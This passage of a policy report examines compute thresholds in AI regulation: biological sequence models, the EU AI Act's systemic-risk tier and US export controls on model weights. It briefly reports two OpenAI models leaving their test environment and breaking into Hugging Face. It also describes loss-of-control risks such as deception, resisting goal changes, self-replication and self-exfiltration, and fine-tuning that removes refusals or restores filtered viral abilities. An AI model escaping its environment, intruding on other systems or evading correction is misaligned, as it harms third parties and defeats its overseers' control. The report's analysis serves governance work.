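| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times | Brixi and colleagues |
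| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times | Brixi and colleagues |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | Brixi and colleagues |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10^23 | 1.4 times | Rivera |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10^22 | about an eighth | Brixi and colleagues |
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10^20 | about 1/470 | Rivera |

The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 both crossed the line, but the smaller versions probably did not. The publicly downloadable version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24, but that figure belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. Even if the small version had been trained on all 771 billion tokens in the dataset, the 6ND formula would give only 6.5 × 10^21. The same formula gives 9.4 × 10^22, just under the line, for the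 smaller Evo 2, which has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens.

Evo 2 appeared a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. Even before then, its developers might not have had to report their plans, because the reporting duty for models applied to "companies", while the duty for computing clusters also covered "individuals, or other organizations or entities". That wording matters more in biology than elsewhere because academic groups build most of the tools.

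While the order was in force, the trigger covered very little. Halstead counted three publicly known models above 10^23 in 2024: ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and Galactica. xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese company, so an American reporting duty would hardly have applied to it. Galactica was a Meta language model trained mostly on text, so Epoch AI thought it likely fell outside the trigger. Of the three, that leaves ESM3. AlphaFold 3 might also have been covered, though a lawyer could ask whether a model that also learns from protein structures was trained primarily on "sequence data".

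Rivera uses AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion to argue that compute is a poor proxy for biological risk. RFdiffusion designs new proteins, which Rivera considers potentially more hazardous than predicting protein shapes, yet it used about 1/645 of AlphaFold 3's compute. Rivera also cites a public benchmark on the effects of mutations, where a lightweight model with a handful of parameters ranked tenth of 72 and beat some much larger models. ESM3's developers, however, found that larger versions solved harder design problems. These findings are compatible because compute helps rank versions of one model but is much less useful for comparing very different kinds of tools, as a regulator must.

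### The word "primarily"

The lower trigger applied only if biological sequences were the main training data. The order did not specify whether to measure this by tokens, operations or stage of training. By any of these measures, a general model also trained on a lot of biology would usually fall under the 10^26 line instead.

Epoch AI estimated the size of this gap. A model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses around ten trillion tokens of data, and public databases hold roughly 7 billion protein sequences. If the average protein has 300 amino acids and each counts as one token, all these sequences come to 2.1 trillion tokens and would make up about a fifth of the model's training data. Training on them would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, twenty times the lower threshold and about twice the compute used to train ESM3. But the developer would not have had to report the model, because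 it would not be primarily biological and its total training compute would be a tenth of the higher threshold.

The exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk. An exempt model might match a specialised one at biology and also explain its results in plain English to someone with little training. A developer who wanted to avoid reporting could add enough text to push biology below half, although this would more than double the training cost. The drafters may have assumed that general models at that scale were not yet good enough at biology to matter. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but the order provided no way to check it except the Secretary of Commerce's next update.

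### Leaving out dangerous data

ESM3 and Evo 2 both came with precautions that the order did not require. For the open version of ESM3, its developers removed viral proteins and other sequences of concern from the training data, and blocked prompts about viruses and toxins. They offered the larger versions only through an online service with safety filters. The Evo 2 team released the model's weights to everyone but trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants.

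The exclusions worked at release. Rivera reports that the open ESM3 became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, with little loss elsewhere. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded kinds of genome poorly and that its scores for human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was effectively random.

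An exclusion is harder to maintain once the weights are public. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get around theirs. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that this had already happened to the first Evo model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which further training recovered some of Evo 2's missing ability. Rivera concludes that filtering protects only when developers also control access to the model. The order's main definition accounted for easy modification of this kind, but the 10^23 trigger did not depend on a model's abilities.

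### Narrow tools and chat models compared

Studies often compare what people can do with and without a chat model, but rarely do this for biological tools. According to Halstead, biological tools are awkward to test because testers might have to create something new and dangerous to find out whether a design works, whereas chatbot testers mostly check whether the model gives away what experts already know.

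Assessors therefore rate biological tools from published results. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an index, compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in which 13 of 57 leading tools were of high concern and another 15 needed a closer look. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they call their ratings subjective. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Peppin and colleagues consider today's biological tools capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk.

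For chat models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence of danger than a finding that the models would help. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes ways to estimate from test results what a lone attacker could do, since test scores alone do not settle this. Overall, the evidence supports some concern about both biological models and chat models, and the concern about chat models is based on more direct testing.

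The comparison is also becoming less useful because general models can now operate the narrow ones. RAND has tested how well seven AI agents choose biological tools and use two of them, including ESM3. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses mainly on tools that contribute to biological design, especially when agents use them. An agent that runs a design tool for its user removes part of the skill barrier that Halstead described, and the training compute of either model alone doesn't show what the two can do together.

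### Rules in 2026 and proposed replacements

Nothing in force in 2026 replaces the 10^23 trigger. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) states that no legally binding requirements exist to reduce the misuse of biological models. It cites a survey of more than 1,100 such models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguards. A 2024 US policy on dangerous pathogen research recommended voluntary reviews for some computer models, but President Trump ordered its replacement in May 2025, and the new version had not appeared a year later. The state laws on frontier models start at 10^26 operations, 44 times the compute used to train Evo 2, and have no lower threshold for biological models. Executive Order 14409 uses a test of cyber ability.

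Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act mentions biological sequences among the things the European Commission may consider when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines a model normally has to generate language, or images or video from text, to count as one. The guidelines also use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, a protein model. They suggest that the Commission could count models that perform a wide range of tasks within biology as general-purpose, or that legislators could let it designate dangerous models that are not.

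Some researchers would regulate the data instead. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers new data that could teach a model how to make pandemic viruses worse. Approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside secure computing environments. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed this kind of control. The scheme assumes that a model needs dangerous data to gain dangerous abilities, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept they would have to revise it if models learned to generalise from harmless sequences.

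Rivera prefers thresholds based on capability, which would require the government to define the abilities of concern and fund tests for them. Hanke and colleagues combine the two approaches. They would have a model reviewed before training if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a dangerous ability or planned to use data from any of the four restricted levels. This is more practical for narrow models than for general ones, because the developer of a narrow biological tool usually knows before training what it is for.

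Hanke and colleagues concede that broad biological models are harder to judge in advance. Evo 2 is an example. Because its developers left out the most sensitive viruses, the data criterion might not have applied to it either. The largest model in the table might not need the review that a small model trained on restricted data would.

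## The EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or recognising faces. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, but not models that do only one thing, however dangerous. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform firms that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the company must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act does not use the term AGI, but this upper tier is the closest European counterpart to the dual-use foundation model.

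### What counts as general

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. It leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Few companies could tell from this definition whether their model is general enough, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission emphasized language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

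The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. By the 6ND formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the models below 10^23 in its list of examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover.

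The definition of a general-purpose model overrides the rule of thumb. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while a broadly capable model qualifies even below 10^23. A carmaker's driving model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which the American reporting trigger arguably covered, would be outside the EU's rules for models because it can only drive. The EU applies the 10^25 threshold only to models that are already general-purpose, so it avoids the most obvious kind of over-inclusion.

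### From general to systemic

The upper tier depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale from the model to products that other firms build on it.

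Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 51 from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission was supposed to specify the tools later. In the meantime, Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

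| How a model enters the tier | Who acts | When the extra duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks | When the model meets the condition |
| The same, but the provider fails to notify | The Commission designates the model and may fine the provider | When the model met the condition, so the decision reaches back in time |
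| Equivalent capabilities or impact | The Commission designates the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | When the provider learns of the decision |

The "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, wherever they are based. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the lighter duties, but they lose that exemption if their model enters the systemic-risk tier.

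### Counting to 10^25

Because the Act counts more than pre-training, how a company counts its compute can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. It then uses 1.5 × 10^24 to have the model generate practice problems for its own training, and keeps the best tenth of them. Fine-tuning takes another 8 × 10^23. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company must count the discarded problems too, because it could not have found the good ones without generating the rest. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the company counted only the problems it kept, the total would be about 9 × 10^24, and it would not have to notify the Commission.

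The guidelines do not count computation used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. The last exclusion matters most, because the smaller model can gain much of the parent's ability.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the compute threshold, and it may know this before training begins. Because providers reserve chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must still track actual compute throughout the model's development.

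### Contesting the presumption

Crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. Under Article 52, the provider may submit evidence with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most direct way to do this is to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's size, data and training methods.

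The procedure favours the Commission. The provider must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Even if the Commission accepts the arguments, it can reverse that decision when the facts change or later designate the same model on other grounds.

A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by showing that its model has safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risks even if it has good filters, and that the filters are part of how the provider manages those risks. The American order took the same approach.

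### Designation below the line

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model that the compute presumption does not cover:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
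- reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The Annex does not weight these criteria or set a minimum score. In its FAQ, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models that underlie AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as answering questions. This criterion comes closest of any in the Annex to the concern about AGI, because an autonomous model with tools can do damage that a more knowledgeable chatbot cannot.

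The criterion on business users has little to do with that concern. A model with ordinary capabilities that 10,000 accounting firms use to draft letters would meet the presumption of reach, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for its "impact" as well as its capabilities. A provider could reply that the definition of systemic risk ties it to high-impact capabilities, so popularity alone cannot create it. The recital on classification supports the Commission, because it mentions significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

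The notification rules also leave a gap for strong models that use little compute. A model belongs to the tier once it matches the most advanced models, because Article 51(1)(a) depends on capability and compute is only evidence of it. But the Commission's guidelines recognise only two triggers for notification: the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a large modification of a model already in the tier. A provider whose model reached the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would apparently have the tier's other duties but no duty to notify the Commission. In practice, the Commission would have to find the model on its own and designate it.

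### How negotiators reached the two tiers

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its uses and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that approach hard to sustain, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on providers of all foundation models. That autumn the negotiators moved towards a tiered scheme, with the heaviest duties for providers of the most capable models.

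In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology itself, and proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to compete with the leading American companies. Parliament's negotiators refused to rely on self-regulation. After three days of talks, Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, limited the heavier duties to a small upper tier of models, and let companies use codes of practice to show that they comply.

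In questions and answers published around the deal, the Commission said that the 10^25 FLOP threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that the capabilities of models above it were not yet well enough understood. Officials gave the same reasoning for the American threshold, but the White House set that one above GPT-4. The EU set its threshold just below GPT-4, so it applied to at least one existing product from the start. No European model was known to exceed it, which probably made it easier for the three governments to accept.

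Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, objected that the threshold was too high. By the Commission's account, it covered one model for certain and perhaps a second, so nearly every other chatbot of 2023 escaped the duties to test for risks and reduce them. A few months later, Jack Clark worried that the threshold was too low. At about $7 million in chip rental for 10^25 FLOP, Clark thought it would cover too many companies. The objections are compatible because Hacker's concerns models that could already do harm in 2023, while Clark's concerns how many companies would be able to afford to train a model above the threshold as computation became cheaper.

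### A moving definition and a fixed number

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. The European Commission's guidelines confirm this. The 10^25 FLOP training-compute threshold, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

The EU threshold can fall far behind the most advanced models. If the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold a year for three years from GPT-4's reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27. A model just over the threshold of 10^25 would then have used less than a hundredth of the leading model's training compute, but the law would still presume that it matched the most advanced models in the world. Its provider would have a good case for rebuttal, since the Commission accepts that how far a model exceeds the threshold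 is relevant. But providers would have to prepare these cases individually, and the Commission would have to decide each one.

The drift looks like over-inclusion if the tier exists to catch the most advanced models, but less so if it exists to catch dangerous ones, because a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent does not become safer when a competitor releases a stronger one. Taken literally, the relative definition would let such a model leave the tier once it fell far enough behind, and in a world with several superhuman systems, a human-level one might not qualify. The fixed compute threshold would keep both models in. The Commission has said that the standard will change as capabilities increase "and risks evolve", so it could refuse to raise the standard past a level that it considers dangerous, though the words "match or exceed" in the definition would make that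 refusal difficult to defend in court.

The legislators foresaw part of the problem in *Recital 111*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. (A recital is a numbered paragraph before the articles of an EU law. It helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties.) They described training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and called the number an "initial threshold", to be adjusted for technical and industrial change and supplemented with benchmarks. They wanted thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is a high standard for a single count of operations.

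Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to adjust. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. But more efficient hardware makes operations cheaper, so more companies can cross the thresholds with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise them. To follow the state of the art, the Commission would have to choose whether to tie the thresholds to a constant level of ability or to a constant position relative to the leaders.

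The Commission's Joint Research Centre set up a pool of experts to advise on which models belong in which category, and it published the study by Erben, Negele and colleagues on training compute. Other studies for the Centre examine how to measure high-impact capabilities directly, how to measure a model's reach, and how to judge a modified model by changes in its behaviour. So far this work has informed the guidelines but has not produced a new numerical threshold. The Commission said in a footnote that it might later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and in the main text it promised to keep looking for criteria that smaller companies could apply easily.

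As of late 2026, no delegated act appears to have changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses and amended dozens of other provisions, but did not change Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII, or the definitions of general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. It restated the Commission's power to change the threshold, which lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. They would normally have three months to consider any new figure before it took effect.

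### How much of the AGI worry "systemic risk" carries

The definition of systemic risk is so broad that it could cover losing control of an AI system, a flood of disinformation or the failure of a widely used product. Recital 110 is more specific. It lists risks that international bodies had identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" or training other models. It also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and interference with critical infrastructure.

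Most of this wording was borrowed. The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at an AI safety summit in November 2023, and the item on self-replication matches a code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed a few days earlier. The borrowing shows that the negotiators wanted these fears in the law, but it is weaker evidence that they thought hard about them, since the same recital gives equal space to bias, threats to privacy and the spread of false content.

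The Code of Practice is more selective. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in the upper tier must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
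- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other risks their models might pose. The four risks do not include bias and illegal content, which are prominent in the recital.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its examples of possible causes include deception, resistance to having its goals changed, self-replication, and models that improve themselves or build other models. This description covers the fear about AGI more fully than the single clause in Executive Order 14110. The Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also includes loss of control over a model among the systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines on incidents also mention "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters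 out of the computers where its developer keeps them.

Companies can refuse to sign the Code. Meta did, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 55 still applies to companies that don't sign, but they must show that they comply by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. A company outside the Code could dispute that loss of control is a systemic risk, though Recital 110 would weaken its case.

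Of the laws examined so far, the AI Act comes closest to regulating AGI under another name, because it combines generality, the most advanced capabilities and loss of control in one category. It is not a full substitute, for two reasons. First, it compares models only with each other, so it does not mark the point at which AI matches human ability. Second, it applies to products. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market only when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that used its strongest model only for internal AI research could therefore argue that the Act does not apply, although some of the risks in the Code, such as a model building better models, would arise there first.

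For models that do reach the market, providers must start assessing and reducing systemic risks before release. These duties apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission treats as starting with its main pre-training run.

### When someone else changes the model

Many companies adapt a model that another company trained, and the Act does not specify when they become providers themselves. The European Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

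Suppose a software company in Lyon fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 2 billion tokens of court judgments. By the 6ND formula, this takes 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^9, or about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The threshold is a third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train the original, or 1.27 × 10^25. The company has used about one 2,600th of that, so it takes on none of Meta's duties as a provider. To cross the threshold, it would have to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $9 million at Clark's 2024 prices. It would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the presumption that the original had high-impact capabilities carries over to a modification this large.

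If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for an original in the upper tier, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If a developer doesn't disclose that its model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a customer who can't estimate the figure faces a threshold twenty times lower than the normal one.

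The Commission used a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would have treated large and small models unequally. It acknowledged that few modifications met the criterion in 2025 and described the rule as mainly for the future.

The ratio of modification compute to original compute is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's trained refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The EU leaves that risk largely with the original provider, which must account for foreseeable changes when assessing its model. The Commission makes developers responsible for large modifications on the grounds that the original provider could not foresee what they would do. This division is sensible while the original provider still controls the model, but once the weights are public, the provider may be unable to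 stop misuse that it can foresee.

The one-third ratio can also leave a model above the threshold with nobody clearly responsible for it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls the ratio only indicative, so it could still hold the second company responsible if the model had changed significantly. It could also designate the model as having systemic risk.

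### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

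The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has moved from very cooperative supervision to expecting companies to have their documents ready, including their own assessment of whether their models are general-purpose and carry systemic risk. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the Office must have a working list of them. Little is publicly known about which providers have notified the Office, whether any have tried to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, or whether the Office has designated any model below the compute threshold.

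Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one main pre-training run as the same model, so an upgrade released in 2026 could keep that deadline if it is built on an older run. This matters for a compute threshold because developers can improve an existing model considerably without a new pre-training run.

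The AI Office has few staff for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began. The Digital Omnibus now entitles the Office to adequate resources, but also makes it responsible for many AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model. Testing a provider's claims about loss of control takes far more expertise than checking a compute figure, so a staff shortage would push the Office back towards relying on compute.

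OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

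OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission reads this to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording fits an attack on a model better than one carried out by a model. If the models were still being tested and had not reached the EU market, OpenAI could also have argued that the reporting duty did not yet apply.

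## Export controls on model weights, from a compute line to named models

Export controls can require a company to get a government licence before it sends a controlled item abroad, and the government can refuse. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act required developers to get a licence before offering a model. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also proposed the quarterly reporting rule, runs export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses.

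The Bureau has applied this power to AI models in two different ways. In January 2025 it published a general rule for closed models above 10^26 operations. In June 2026 the department sent one company a private letter about two named models.

### The control entry of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips and limited how much computing power companies in most countries could buy. It also added an entry, 4E091, to the list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. A briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), quotes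 the Bureau's explanation that training compute is "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model".

In its opening account of the risks, the Bureau lists things that people might do with a model: advanced military and intelligence applications, easier development of weapons of mass destruction by non-experts, powerful cyberattacks, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. It omits loss of human control, which Executive Order 14110 had included, so there is a weaker case for reading this rule as a stand-in for AGI than for reading the order or the AI Act that way.

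A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could send them to most places without one if the receiving facility met set security standards. An American developer could have put its model in a secure data centre in Poland, which was not one of the 18, but not in one in China or Russia. The Bureau also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on controlled chips, a category that included nearly all advanced chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would even learn of this claim, let alone comply with it.

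The entry controlled a model's weights but not its answers, a distinction that mattered a great deal in 2026. Someone in Warsaw or Shanghai who typed questions into a model running in Virginia would have received answers but not the weights.

### A line that rose with open models

The Bureau exempted any model whose weights were published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, even if they had used more than 10^26 operations, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), "less powerful" meant trained with fewer operations. The threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the most compute used to train any published model, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards".

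Suppose the largest published model is at first Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and other developers later publish two larger ones. The export controls would have treated two closed models, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations, as follows.

| Largest published model | Working threshold | Closed model at 1.5 × 10^26 | Closed model at 4 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
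| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt | Controlled |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |

Neither closed model changes at any point in the table. Each becomes exempt because someone else has given away a larger one.

The rule also needed an exemption for closed models built on published ones. Otherwise, if a company privately tuned the open model in the last row with another 3 × 10^25 operations, the total of 5.3 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, and a lightly altered copy of a free model would need a licence. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau allowed extra training of up to 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The allowance here is about 5 × 10^25, so the tuned model is exempt.

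The rule assumed that a closed model is dangerous to the extent that it outperforms models anyone can download. This assumption is sensible for competition with China, because a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good model for free. It makes less sense for terrorism. If the largest open model could help terrorists, the rule would still have left it uncontrolled, along with every closed model trained with less compute. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, but it compares a model with the most advanced models, whether open or closed.

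The Bureau measured the lead in operations, which only roughly track ability. Suppose an efficient developer publishes a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations and performs as well as a closed model that took 2 × 10^26. The closed model no longer offers a foreign buyer anything new, but its developer would still have needed a licence. Conversely, an inefficiently trained open model of 10^27 operations would have raised the threshold to 10^27 and exempted much better closed models from the licence requirement. Because the exemption covered "any" published model, a Chinese laboratory could apparently have moved the American threshold.

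Epoch AI compares models' abilities using an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that the best open models trail the best models overall by an average of three months. If the threshold had been based on this measure of ability, the control on a typical leading model would have lapsed in about three months.

A developer knew its own training compute, but to locate the threshold it also needed the figure for the largest open model, which publishers don't always disclose. ArentFox Schiff told companies that they could classify their own models using Bureau guidance or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the Bureau to decide.

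Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that only two publicly available models had passed 10^26 operations by April 2025. They projected the world's supply of AI compute, divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. They also tried a relative threshold, a tenth of the largest training run to date, and found that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The Bureau's threshold was also relative, but it was tied to the largest open model, so the number of controlled models would have depended on which models Meta and its Chinese rivals released openly.

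### Withdrawal in May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Gibson Dunn had advised clients in January to start preparing, because it expected the new administration to share the policy's aims and keep enough of the rule to justify the work. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so no company had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

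In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last complaint concerns the limits on chips much more than the control on weights. The announcement does not criticize the 10^26 threshold or the use of compute as a proxy, so the withdrawal is poor evidence about whether the threshold would have worked. The Bureau promised a replacement rule, but when the department next acted on a model, 13 months later, it had no entry for model weights to rely on.

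### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had just released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that blocked most help with hacking, among other things. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a limited group. On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use either version. That included people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

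Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned customers that the order could also cover software that automatically passes requests to the models, if foreign staff use it.

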